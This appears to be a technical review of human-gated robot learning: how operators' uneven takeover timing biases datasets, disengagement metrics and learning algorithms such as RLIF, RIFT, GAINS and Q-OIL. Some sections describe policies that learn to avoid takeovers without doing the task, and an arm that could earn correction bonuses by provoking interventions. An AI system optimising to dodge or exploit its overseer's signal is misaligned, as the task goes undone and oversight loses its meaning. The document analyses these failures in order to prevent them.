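| Tolerant | 0.56 | 1, 2 and 3 | 53% |

With doubt at level 3, the same policy in the same state would trigger a warning under the cautious operator's threshold but not under the tolerant operator's. The estimate doesn't match either operator's judgment very well. Because τ is an average, some takeovers happen at doubt levels below it, so the estimated safe set includes states in which the operator took over.

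A hazard that no operator recognises adds nothing to the log, and the ensemble may not detect it either. If every network learns from recordings in which the arm wipes too hard, they may all propose the same excessive force. Their disagreement is then close to zero, so the system counts the wipe as safe.

Ahmed and Begum found this kind of agreement when they trained five versions of a policy for picking up candy with a robot arm, each from a different random starting point. They tested whether disagreement between the versions could identify unsafe states in 480 runs. It scored 0.525, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the policy failed in familiar situations, the five versions tended to choose the same wrong action.

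The researchers' own monitor scored 0.999, but it was trained on about 500 simulated runs, about 40 per cent of which were failures. Careful supervision keeps such failures out of a human-gated dataset.

A threshold on disagreement can also be too easy to meet. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) set the threshold using an expert's data and rewarded a learning policy when disagreement stayed below it. For one type of policy, disagreement was below the threshold so often that nearly everything earned a reward.

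These results are compatible with the driving experiment. Doubt measures how unfamiliar a situation is to the networks, and it can be a good warning when unfamiliar situations are also dangerous. Kelly and colleagues checked their threshold against obstacles and road edges, which the operator could see. That check provides little evidence of how well the threshold works for dangers the operator couldn't see or didn't recognise.

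### Why fewer takeovers can mean more missed hazards

The number of necessary takeovers is N × t, where N is the number of hazardous events and t is the share in which the operator takes over. The operator misses the other N × (1 − t) events. Takeovers can therefore fall because operators are missing a larger share of hazards, though teams often treat the drop as a sign that the robot is becoming safer.

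The number of takeovers can fall because N fell, because t fell, or both. In the table, the operator makes no needless takeovers.

| Period | Hazardous events | Share caught | Takeovers | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| Later, less attentive operator | 150 | 60% | 90 | 60 |
| Later, equally attentive operator | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |

With the less attentive operator, takeovers halve to 90 while misses triple to 60. The policy causes 25 per cent fewer hazardous events, but a team judging it by takeovers would infer a 50 per cent improvement. The robot and operator together have become less safe because the operator misses more hazards. A team that sees only the 90 takeovers can't tell whether the operator missed 10 hazards or 60.

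*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore separates the supervised system from the policy inside it. If k of n runs end in known harm and m end in a takeover with an unknown outcome, the share that would have ended in harm without takeovers lies between

k / n and (k + m) / n

Suppose each period in the table has 1,000 runs, with at most one event per run, and every miss causes harm. The policy alone would have caused harm in 2 to 20 per cent of runs in the early period and 6 to 15 per cent later, with the less attentive operator. These ranges overlap, so the records alone don't prove that the policy improved. For example, if 80 of the 180 early takeovers were needless and all 90 later ones were necessary, the policy's rate of harm would have risen from 12 to 15 per cent.

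A team can narrow the range by working out what would have happened without each takeover, but this requires good evidence. Calling a takeover precautionary doesn't show that the run would have ended safely without it.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, California required companies that test self-driving cars to publish counts of disengagements, events in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The latest annual reports cover more than 9 million test miles, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The department says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

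People compared disengagement rates anyway. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Apple had gone from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a year, while greatly reducing its test mileage. These figures alone can't show how much of the change came from better software, easier roads or different decisions by drivers about when to take over. In the same article, Waymo, another company that tests self-driving cars, says the measure gives no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Waymo had an interest in how the public judged its cars, but independent arguments support its view.

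*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, because improvements to the car change how well drivers can supervise it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the rate may fall simply because drivers come to trust the car. Publishing the count can also give a company that wants a better figure a reason to ask its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

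According to *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover and counted only those where something bad would have followed. This lets drivers take over whenever they have doubts without making the company look worse. But the simulations begin with a takeover, so they can't find hazards that the driver missed.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included precautionary takeovers. Companies must instead report events such as system failures, hard braking and driverless cars getting stuck.

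Hard braking depends less on the driver as a measure, because instruments can record it even if the driver sees nothing wrong. A system failure during testing with a driver counts only if the driver takes over in response, so the failure count depends partly on the driver.

### How robot papers report takeovers

Research on robot arms has no single measure of intervention. Some papers count takeovers, while *Mulligan* and *I3L* report the share of time a person was in control. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, defines the intervention rate as the average share of time steps with an active intervention, which can include a stop or a request for help. By this measure, one 60-step correction counts the same as six 10-step corrections. The survey recommends also reporting what system triggers interventions and how researchers calibrated it. When a person decides whether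 to intervene, the equivalent would be to report the instructions they were given and some measure of their threshold for intervening.

Those instructions can change the count considerably. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* asks the operator to control all of the first three to five runs, and then not to intervene the first time the robot deviates severely. If a severe deviation happens twice in the same place, the operator should step in earlier on the next run. After five failures in a row, the operator should again control a whole run. The procedure therefore produces a drop in takeovers after the first few runs, whether or not the robot has improved. The paper uses one operator throughout for consistency and acknowledges that people can't follow the rules exactly.

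*Habilis-β* (2026) relies less on the operator's judgment. The robot repeats a task, typically for an hour, and the paper counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or, in tests on a real robot, the operator stops it. Because of the time limit, a stall is counted even if nobody is paying attention. But an arm that wiped the table too hard for the whole hour could finish every cycle on time with no interventions counted.

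## Can the learning algorithm make up for uneven judgment?

A team can change how the training software uses operators' takeovers after they are recorded, though it can no longer make the operators more consistent in those recordings. Statisticians have long worked with data selected by people's decisions, and robotics researchers have designed learning algorithms that allow for late, needless or clumsy takeovers. Most of these methods need operators to react to a danger at least some of the time.

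### Weighting corrections by their probability

Inverse-probability weighting gives each example a weight of one divided by its chance of entering the dataset. An example with a one in ten chance counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar cases that are missing.

In the four-level example, the cautious operator starts a correction at level 4 in 3 per cent of drifts, so each of those corrections gets a weight of 33.

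| Danger level | Corrections in 1,000 drifts | Probability per drift | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 480 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 288 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.03 | 33 |

After weighting, every level counts as much as 1,000 corrections would, but the software still has only 30 examples from level 4. One of them counts as much as 16 corrections from level 2, so a single clumsy rescue can do a lot of damage. A common formula for the information that remains after weighting is

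effective number of examples = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

It gives 368 for the cautious operator's 998 corrections. In a dataset of 100 drifts, the team would expect three level-4 corrections, and about one in 20 such datasets would contain none. Capping the weights makes the results less erratic but brings back part of the imbalance.

The probabilities in the table are invented. A real team has to estimate them from logs that include states where the operator did not take over, and the estimates can account only for what the logs record. In the earlier example of the door behind the camera, the operator took over in 9 of the 10 passes when someone was coming through and in 9 of the other 90. If the dataset contains only the robot's camera images, all 100 passes look alike and every correction gets a weight of 5.6, so half of the total weight still goes to corrections that made room for a person. If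 a second camera records the door, those corrections get a weight of 1.1 and the others get 10. Their total weights are then 10 and 90, which matches how often each situation occurred.

Weighting also requires overlap: every kind of state must have some chance of a correction. As that chance approaches zero, the weight grows without limit, and at zero it is undefined. If the operator takes over in only one of the arm's 1,000 hard wipes, that correction gets a weight of 1,000, even if the reason for taking over was a missed stain.

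### Estimating corrections that nobody made

Selection models, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, can allow for influences that the dataset doesn't record. One equation describes whether the operator takes over and a second describes the correction. Let y be the distance by which the operator pulls the cup back, and x the recorded state:

takeover if u(x) + e₁ > 0

y = f(x) + e₂

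The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for unrecorded influences. A person at the door might make the operator both more likely to take over and inclined to pull the cup further, so the recorded pulls are longer than the recorded state alone would justify. Suppose that e₁ and e₂ follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, and that their spreads are 1 and σ. The average recorded pull is then

f(x) + ρ × σ × φ(u) / Φ(u)

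Here φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u, and Φ(u) is the area under the curve to the left of u, which equals the takeover probability. When ρ is 0.5 and σ is 4 centimetres, the recorded pulls are on average 2.9 centimetres too long if the operator takes over in 18 per cent of passes, but only about a millimetre too long if the operator takes over in 97 per cent. The model subtracts this excess.

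This extra power depends on the bell-curve assumption, which nobody can check in states without takeovers. In practice, the method also needs something that changes the chance of a takeover without changing the right correction. The staff rota changes that chance, because a cautious operator takes over earlier than a tolerant one. But it doesn't meet the second condition in the bottle example, where the two operators also steered round different sides of the bottle.

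A selection model can produce an estimate even for a state where nobody ever took over. But that estimate comes entirely from the assumed equations, so it can't replace seeing what a person would do there.

### Learning from what operators leave alone

*MILE* builds its model of the takeover decision into the learning algorithm. In the model, the operator decides whether to take over before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, illustrates this with a robot moving quickly towards a glass. People are likely to step in if they expect a collision, but less likely if the glass is empty.

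Let a be the action the operator would take in state s, and a′ an action they expect from the robot. The model gives the probability of a takeover as

P(takeover) = Φ( ln π_h(a | s) − average of ln π_h(a′ | s) − c )

averaged over the actions the operator might take. π_h is the operator's own way of doing the task, and c is the effort of taking over. The logarithms stand in for the values of the actions, because the model assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. The software therefore needs no separate score for how well the task is going.

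Suppose the cup is near the edge, and the operator would move it inwards but expects the robot to move it outwards. If the operator is eight times as likely to choose inwards as outwards, the difference in logarithms is about 2.1. The chance of a takeover is then 86 per cent if c is 1 and 18 per cent if c is 3.

Training jointly fits the policy, which also stands in for π_h, and a second neural network that represents what the operator expects the robot to do. Half of the training objective rewards correct predictions of when the operator takes over, and the other half rewards matching the operator's actions. The policy also learns when the operator leaves the robot alone, because training then lowers the predicted chance of a takeover in that state, partly by making the expected robot actions more probable under the policy.

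In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat the best of the other methods. However, the simulated operators took over according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage. When one person supervised a real arm fitting an octagonal block into a box, MILE's policy reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three runs each. HG-DAgger and the other imitation methods hardly improved.

The user study tested the takeover model. Ten people aged 20 to 28 watched three runs to learn what the robot could do, then supervised it on the same block task. They supervised five runs in the first round and two in each of the next five, with retraining between rounds. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds or a rule that always predicts no takeover. That rule would have been right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time, given how often people intervened.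 Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed as adequate, but they did not compare it with other learning methods.

The model uses only the current state, although Teegavarapu and colleagues found that recent setbacks predict takeovers better than a poor current action does. It also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. The researchers set c by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, rather than for each person. If a cautious and a tolerant operator share one value of c, training treats the tolerant operator's inaction as stronger approval than it is.

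### Recording how tolerant the operator was

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* comes closer to an algorithm that adjusts for the operator. Its method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, attaches a tolerance α to each takeover. People report roughly how much error they had let build up, either after a takeover or after data collection ends.

The software then cuts the recordings into short segments. It pairs segments that ended in a takeover with segments that an equally or less tolerant operator left alone, and treats the first of each pair as worse. With C₁ and C₂ as the total costs that a neural network assigns to the two segments, the predicted probability that the first is worse is

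P = e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂)

Costs of 3 and 1, for example, give a prediction of 88 per cent. Training adjusts the costs until these predictions fit the valid pairs. To set the scale of the costs, the software also adds random errors to the operator's actions and trains the network to output the size of each error as its cost. The final policy imitates the corrections and keeps the learned cost low in every state, including those where nobody took over.

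In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, the method outperformed methods that ignore delays. It models one expert whose tolerance changes over time, so it would have to be extended to cover several operators. Each operator would also have to know how late they reacted, and one who was reading a message when the cup began to drift may not know.

### Why avoiding takeovers can leave the task undone

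RLIF penalises the action before each takeover, without modelling the operator's expectations. In simulation, Luo and colleagues separated how well an operator judges the robot from how well the operator can do the task. Their programmed operator took over with high probability, such as 95 per cent, whenever the robot's action was worse than the operator's by more than a margin δ. They used a separate value function to compare the actions, so an operator could spot mistakes accurately and still correct them badly. A small δ represents a cautious operator and a large δ a tolerant one. They also tried takeovers at random moments, and found that RLIF's performance depends on how the operator decides when to take over.

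Pronovost and colleagues explain this dependence with geometry. Suppose an arm can carry the cup down the middle of the table, carry it along the edge, or hold it still. A policy can mix these behaviours, so every possible policy is a point in a triangle with one behaviour at each corner. If the operator takes over only near the edge, no policy on the side joining "middle" and "still" causes a takeover. An algorithm that only minimises takeovers therefore rates these policies equally, although always using the middle delivers every cup and always holding still delivers none.

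The proof extends this to any number of states and actions. Write d(s, a) for the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting less, and φ(s, a) for the takeover probability there. The takeover rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

The possible values of d form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions. Because I(d) is a weighted sum, it reaches its minimum on a face of the polytope. That face may be a single corner or a large flat side containing many policies.

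Pronovost and colleagues call an operator's takeovers informative if all the policies on that face do the task about equally well. They measure this by the largest difference in true reward between any two of these policies. In the cup example, with a reward of 1 for each delivery, the difference is 1, so the takeovers provide little information about the task. If the operator also takes over whenever the arm holds still, only the middle route remains and the difference is zero. An operator who reacts only to danger therefore gives this kind of algorithm less to learn from than one who also reacts to lack of progress.

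The simulated lander stayed in the air when its supervisor objected only to fast descents near the ground. This happened because RLIF's underlying algorithm breaks ties in favour of varied actions, which does not encourage landing.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

The remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), breaks ties in favour of what the robot already did before this training. It starts from an earlier policy π₀, perhaps one trained on demonstrations, and maximises the sum over time of

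−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀)

D measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of π₀, and ω sets how much that difference counts. If π₀ usually carried cups and seldom held them still, RIFT favours the middle route over doing nothing. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the ideal solution never has a higher takeover rate than π₀, and has a lower one unless π₀ was already at the minimum.

RIFT landed the simulated craft successfully. The researchers also tested how it coped with late and unreliable supervisors, all of them computer programs.

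| Supervisor's behaviour | RLIF: successful landings | RIFT: successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over on time | 62–66% | 99% |
| Takes over 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps where it should take over | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops about 99% of otherwise good runs | 59% | 61% |

RIFT tolerates so many misses because they happen at random. If the supervisor misses a share p of bad steps, the average penalty for a bad step is −(1 − p). With p at 0.99, this is −0.01, still worse than the zero for a harmless step, and 2.5 million training steps are enough to reveal the difference. A real robot can't practise for that long. Needless stops do more harm because each one ends the run, so the policy rarely reaches the later steps.

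RIFT depends heavily on π₀, the earlier policy it stays close to. When the researchers trained π₀ only on takeovers, it landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed that. If π₀ wipes tables too hard, staying close to it means the robot keeps wiping too hard.

### Allowing for inconsistent timing

In their replay experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the same person may take over at quite different moments in the same video. Their algorithm, GAINS, therefore estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action, whereas most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate only the average.

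The policy earns 10 points for completing the task and loses 1 for the step before a takeover. Suppose one way of pushing a box earns 10 half the time and −1 the other half, while a gentler push always earns 4. The first push has the higher average, 4.5. But GAINS compares candidate actions by the average of their worst outcomes, and in some tasks it uses the worst half. That average would be −1 for the first push and 4 for the second, so the robot would push gently. The software also discards the highest estimates when it calculates the values it learns from.

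The researchers report that GAINS had 22 per cent higher task success than RLIF on average, but they do not explain how they calculated that average. In the box-arranging task, where GAINS reached 94 per cent, they give its lead over RLIF as 44 per cent. They also report that GAINS recovered from disturbances 11 to 43 per cent better than the other methods they tested. The 43 per cent improvement was over HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method that learns from corrections without penalising takeovers.

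In the simulations, people decided when to take over, but trained programs carried out the corrections. The researchers had used GAINS itself to train the programs for box arranging and rope straightening, the two tasks in which GAINS clearly beat the other methods, so the corrections may have suited GAINS better than they suited the others. RLIF had a different advantage, because it also received rewards for success. Without them, it did about as well for the first 3,000 steps of a cabinet-opening task and then deteriorated, apparently because it was learning to avoid takeovers rather than to open the cabinet. Pronovost and colleagues' geometry predicts this kind of failure.

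Two tests on real robot arms, in which people made the corrections, support the method and avoid that complication. GAINS reached over 90 per cent success within 35 to 60 minutes at both picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. RLIF did poorly with the plug, which the researchers attribute to the operator taking over late or inaccurately when the socket was hard to see.

### Treating corrections as hints

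Q-OIL, the algorithm by Teegavarapu and colleagues, rewards the correction but does not penalise the action before it. They designed it for corrections that are often poor. They estimate that a typical human action during a correction left the robot about three times as many steps from success as the best available action would have. Copying such actions would limit the policy, so Q-OIL uses them to suggest where the robot should explore.

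Each step of a correction earns a small bonus b on top of the reward for completing the task. Suppose b is 0.5, finishing the task earns 1, and a correction lasts 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole correction is worth about 9 points. An arm that learned from the combined reward would therefore earn the most by pushing the cup towards the edge and waiting for someone to take over.

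To prevent this, Q-OIL trains two value functions:

- The task critic learns only from the reward for completing the task.
- The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step, but uses the task critic to estimate everything that follows.

The learner therefore favors the steps in a correction without favoring the drift that led to it. The policy follows the optimistic critic and also imitates the corrections slightly. As operators take over less often, bonuses become rarer and the task reward becomes the main influence on learning. In simulation, the two-critic version worked across a fiftyfold range of bonus sizes, whereas a single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

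On a real single-armed robot with one supervisor, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the methods it was compared with, and required almost 30 per cent less human effort. In a two-armed task, putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, it succeeded in 50 per cent of 30 trials. A method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation, but had no bonus, never completed the task. Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers during training, compared with 36 for the other method. These are good results for coping with poor corrections, but none of the experiments tested operators who differ in caution.

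### Rankings that depend on the simulated operator

Because experiments with people are slow, researchers often use simulated operators to choose between algorithms. In the comparison by Teegavarapu and colleagues, only the progress model gave the same ranking of six algorithms as their experiments with real participants.

The ranking changed with the other two simulated operators. HIL-SERL improved when takeovers came at random, while takeovers that followed poor individual actions hurt it and helped HG-DAgger. Six algorithms can finish in 720 orders, so the progress model's perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck. But HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time available with people, so their order may mean little. Three of the six algorithms were also closely related: Q-OIL and two versions of it, one without imitation and one without the bonus.

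The finding matters for the other results in this field, because each group chose a different kind of operator.

| Algorithm | Who decided when to take over in simulation | Who supervised the real robots |
|---|---|---|
| MILE | A program that followed MILE's own model | One person, and ten in the user study |
| RLIF | Programs that compared the values of actions or acted at random | A person |
| RIFT | Programs that compared the values of actions or followed safety rules | No real robots |
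| GAINS | People, while programs made the corrections | People |
| Q-OIL | Programs, and four people in a separate test | One person on the single-armed tasks |

RLIF beat variants of DAgger by a wide margin in Luo and colleagues' tests with programmed operators, but HG-DAgger learned more than RLIF from the human participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study. The amount of training also differed, so the change in operators may not fully explain the reversal. A team choosing an algorithm should still test the candidates with its own operators.

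Algorithms that don't interpret takeovers as signals also depend on when the takeovers happen. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reports that the timing of human interventions significantly affected how well HIL-SERL and ConRFT, another reinforcement learning method, converged on real robots.

### Hazards that need another signal

Random misses weaken the signal from takeovers, but an operator who never reacts to a hazard removes it. The average penalty is −(1 − p), where p is the probability that the operator misses the hazard. If the operator always misses it, the penalty is zero, and more training can't help because the data contain no difference to learn from.

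In one of the lander experiments, the programmed supervisor responded only to the craft's horizontal movement. RIFT learned to avoid takeovers and usually landed, but when it failed, it crashed into the ground, which the supervisor had never intervened to prevent.

The outcome of the task can supply some of the missing information. GAINS and Q-OIL both reward success, so they can learn from a dropped cup even if the operator did nothing. Rare accidents are harder to account for. Suppose carrying soup over a keyboard scores 10 points in 99 per cent of trips and −1 in the 1 per cent that end in a spill. The worst half of these outcomes averages 9.78. With Zhang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.97, a safe detour that takes one extra step scores 9.7, so even an algorithm that judged each route by its worst half of outcomes would choose the route over the keyboard. If a spill scored −100,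 that average would fall to 7.8 and a detour of up to eight extra steps would be worthwhile. Somebody still has to decide how bad a spill is, but they can do so once, in advance, instead of relying on an operator to react on every trip.

A sensor can detect risky behaviour that the operator misses because the outcome looks fine. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues also subtracted a point whenever the robot left its workspace, moved too fast or hit itself, whether or not the operator noticed. The same could work for the arm that wipes tables too hard. If the operator takes over in 5 per cent of hard wipes and 5 per cent of gentle ones, both average −0.05 points, so training doesn't favour gentle wiping. If a force sensor also subtracts a point for every hard wipe, hard wipes average −1.05 and gentle ones still average −0.05, even though the operator behaves as before.

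## Can data collection be arranged to catch what operators miss?

No algorithm can learn from a takeover that never happened, but a team can collect the next batch of data differently. It can let the robot ask for help, show operators more of what the robot is doing, and take some examples from moments when nobody took over.

### Letting the robot ask for help

In robot-gated learning, software decides when to call the operator. The software doesn't get distracted, and most participants in the tunnel study said they would prefer this arrangement. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, notes that the software has to call the operator early enough to prevent a failure but rarely enough to limit the operator's work.

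Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, gave the robot two reasons to ask. A state is novel if an ensemble of policies disagrees about what to do there. It is risky if the robot seems unlikely to finish the task from there:

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q estimates the chance of success after action a in state s, giving less weight to later successes. The team chooses a budget, such as 1 per cent of steps, and the software sets each threshold so that that share of the states visited so far exceeds it.

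In a simulated task, a robot had to thread a ring onto a cylinder. The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, and the one trained with HG-DAgger succeeded in 57. Removing either of ThriftyDAgger's two tests reduced its successes to 49. However, the operator performed about 44 actions per successful training run with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger, so better timing may not explain the whole gain.

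The benefit was clearer when 10 people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average when they signaled for help, and 5.1 when people had to watch all three and decide when to step in. People also performed slightly fewer actions when the robots signaled. ThriftyDAgger therefore seems most useful when operators' attention is divided.

Flagging states that are novel or have high predicted risk would not catch a robot arm that wipes tables too hard. The arm has wiped this way many times, so the state isn't novel, and the table gets clean, so the predicted risk is low. The team could count a hard wipe as a failure, which would raise the predicted risk, but it would need a force sensor to detect one.

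### Teaching the robot when people take over

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives a driving example in which the car ahead turns suddenly. The expert takes over, but the policy's uncertainty gives no warning. The paper's method, AIM, trains the robot to ask for help when the expert would have taken over.

The expert first supervises one or two runs in the usual way. The software then learns a score for each action in the states where the expert was in control:

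- The expert's own action should score −1.
- The robot's action should score +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount.

A second training rule passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the robot can ask before it makes a mistake. It asks when an action's score falls in the top 5 per cent of its recent scores.

In simulated driving, AIM's policy completed 82 per cent of test drives, compared with 58 per cent for ThriftyDAgger and 61 per cent for HG-DAgger. Each method used 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For HG-DAgger, those steps included time the expert spent watching, so its policy learned from only about 900 expert actions.

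The experts in the AIM experiment were neural networks that took over whenever the robot's action differed enough from their own. They never looked away or got used to a risk, so the experiment can't show what AIM learns from an operator who does. The training rule suggests that if an operator always lets soup pass over a keyboard, that state gets no label and its score depends only on what follows. If no takeover follows either, the score stays low and the robot doesn't ask for help.

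Occasional lapses should do less harm than consistent omissions. An operator who misses one slipping cup while reading a message has probably corrected others, so the robot can still learn to ask about every slipping cup. AIM could therefore make up for occasional inattention, but it would copy an omission that the operator makes every time.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate from video how much of a task the robot has completed. The robot asks for help if the estimate drops sharply or stops rising. On four simulated tasks, the method reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs in which the robot asked for help and the share of successful runs in which it didn't.

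Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people also tend to take over after poor recent progress, so a progress test probably misses many of the same risks they do. For example, it wouldn't flag a robot that is carrying soup over a keyboard while moving steadily toward its goal. But the test doesn't depend on attention, so it could still catch setbacks and stalls that an operator misses while looking away.

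### Learning from where people slow down

Operators may reveal a hazard in the way they move, even if they never take over for it. People slow down in narrow spaces, and Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, use this to estimate how much precision a state requires. If μ and σ are the average and spread of people's speed in a state, one version of their measure is

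risk = policy uncertainty / (μ + σ)

Suppose people carry a cup at 20 centimetres a second in the middle of the table, with a spread of 5, and at 4 centimetres a second near the edge, with a spread of 1. The same uncertainty then counts five times as much near the edge.

Four people used the method to train a real robot arm to reach a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring with 2 millimetres of clearance. All the training runs succeeded, compared with about 40 per cent when the robot asked for help based on uncertainty alone. With the method, the robot also handed over control less often.

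The participants had practised until they succeeded consistently. Oh and Matsubara warn that someone in a hurry may move fast even where precision matters. An operator who can't feel force has no reason to slow down when wiping too hard. Because the formula multiplies by uncertainty, the calculated risk is close to zero if all the networks output the same wrong action, however narrow the gap.

The robot can request help while operators remain free to take over whenever they want. Suppose the operator misses 30 per cent of hazards and the software misses 20 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 6 per cent. If the software misses only hazards that the operator also misses, together they miss 20 per cent. A test based on something the operator can't see, such as force, is more useful than its detection rate suggests because its misses are less likely to overlap with the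 operator's.

### Showing operators what the robot will do next

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHIL, a system that uses a headset to show operators the policy's next 1.5 seconds of movement, drawn in the workspace. PHIL updates the path every half second, and operators take over if they don't like where it leads. The display helps with movements that operators can't foresee. It draws the positions the policy has commanded, so in the earlier example of the stuck drawer, the path would probably run through the drawer front.

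The researchers collected five runs with corrections on each of four real tasks, with and without the preview, and tested each policy 25 times. The table gives average success rates across the tasks.

| Corrections collected | Trained by imitation (HG-DAgger) | Trained to prefer corrections over the robot's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Mixture: two runs with preview, three without | 52% | 12% |

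With HG-DAgger, the preview alone made little difference on average, and it lowered success in towel folding. A mixture of early and late corrections did better than either kind alone on all four tasks, which is some of the most direct evidence that a policy can benefit from both. But the second training method, which compares each correction with the movement the policy had planned, did worst with the mixture on every task. A team should therefore choose its training method before deciding how early operators should take over.

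Policies trained on corrections collected with the preview also made fewer recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. But earlier takeovers leave fewer corrections from dangerous states. The preview also shows only where the gripper will go, so a hard wipe and a gentle one could still look much the same.

Force feedback helped the operators studied by Yan and colleagues while they were controlling the robot. An operator who is watching a policy control the robot also needs this kind of information, perhaps as a tone that rises with force or a warning when a motor gets hot. If the team knows the safe limit, it is simpler to have the robot stop there and ask the operator. A tone or warning is more useful when the limit depends on the situation, such as whether the arm is holding a steel mug or a paper cup.

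### Feedback after each run

Operators can also learn afterwards what they missed. Software by Narayanan and colleagues combines video with the robot's logs and gives written advice after each demonstration. In a check of 100 demonstrations, it flagged 24 of the 28 failures and 2 of the 72 successes. It took 20 to 43 seconds to respond, while an expert needed about 15 seconds to review a run.

Three novices then each tried a handover task 30 times. The one who received feedback succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts, and the others in 67 and 53 per cent. With so few people, the difference could simply reflect who was better at the task.

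The study covered demonstrations, but a team could give similar feedback on supervision by showing operators the force log for a period when they did not intervene. This feedback should focus on misses and needless takeovers, because giving it after every uneventful run could strengthen the low-prevalence effect.

### Comparing operators on the same recordings

To find out how operators differ, a team can have them mark the same recorded runs separately. Jiang and colleagues used shared recordings in the tunnel study, but none of those runs were harmless. A calibration set also needs harmless runs so that the team can identify needless takeovers.

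*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) shows how much people can disagree about when to intervene. Three people used the same written rules to decide which of an autonomous agent's 56 actions called for an intervention. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. The possible interventions included asking the agent to reflect or clarify, so the figures may not hold for robot arms, but the same calculation can be used there.

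The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p_o is the share of actions on which two people agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The two people who flagged 8 and 6 actions flagged 3 of the same ones. They agreed on 86 per cent of the actions, mostly because neither flagged them. Chance alone would produce 78 per cent agreement, so κ, which corrects for chance, is only 0.35.

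The person who flagged 6 actions and the person who flagged 15 had no flagged actions in common, and their κ was −0.18. If they had differed only in their thresholds, all 6 would have been among the 15, and κ would have been 0.49. A team can therefore use the overlap to decide what to discuss. If one operator's takeovers are a subset of another's, the two can discuss how long to wait before taking over. If their takeovers don't overlap, each may know about hazards that the other overlooks. The team should then add both sets of hazards to a shared list, because pressing everyone to agree could lose those that only one person recognises.

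Calibration takes time because a short test gives an imprecise score. An operator who catches 80 per cent of dangerous runs could easily score anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent on a test with 20 of them. The same person may also mark a different moment on a second viewing, so the test should include some recordings twice.

The team should record who made each correction, which policy version was running, and whether the operator or the robot started the handover. Without this record, nobody can check whose judgment shaped which part of the dataset. Operators who expect the team to rank them may change when they intervene, so the team should explain what the record is for.

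### Reviewing what nobody corrected

*DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a robot that folds clothes, treats the takeover rate as a practical sign of whether the team needs more corrections. But the rate also falls when operators miss more moments when they should take over.

To estimate how many hazards operators missed, someone who wasn't supervising at the time can watch a random sample of the stretches without takeovers, with the force and temperature logs next to the video. Suppose the dataset contains 10,000 such stretches, each a minute long, and the reviewer finds hazards in 6 out of 200. The best estimate is 300 missed hazards in the whole dataset, with a 95 per cent range of about 110 to 640. If operators made 100 necessary takeovers in the same period, they probably caught about a quarter of all hazards.

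Each stretch also has a known chance of review, here 1 in 50, which gives weighting methods the overlap they need. But a review produces only labels. These are enough for a method that penalises bad actions, but a policy that learns by imitation needs corrections, so someone has to recreate the state and show what to do.

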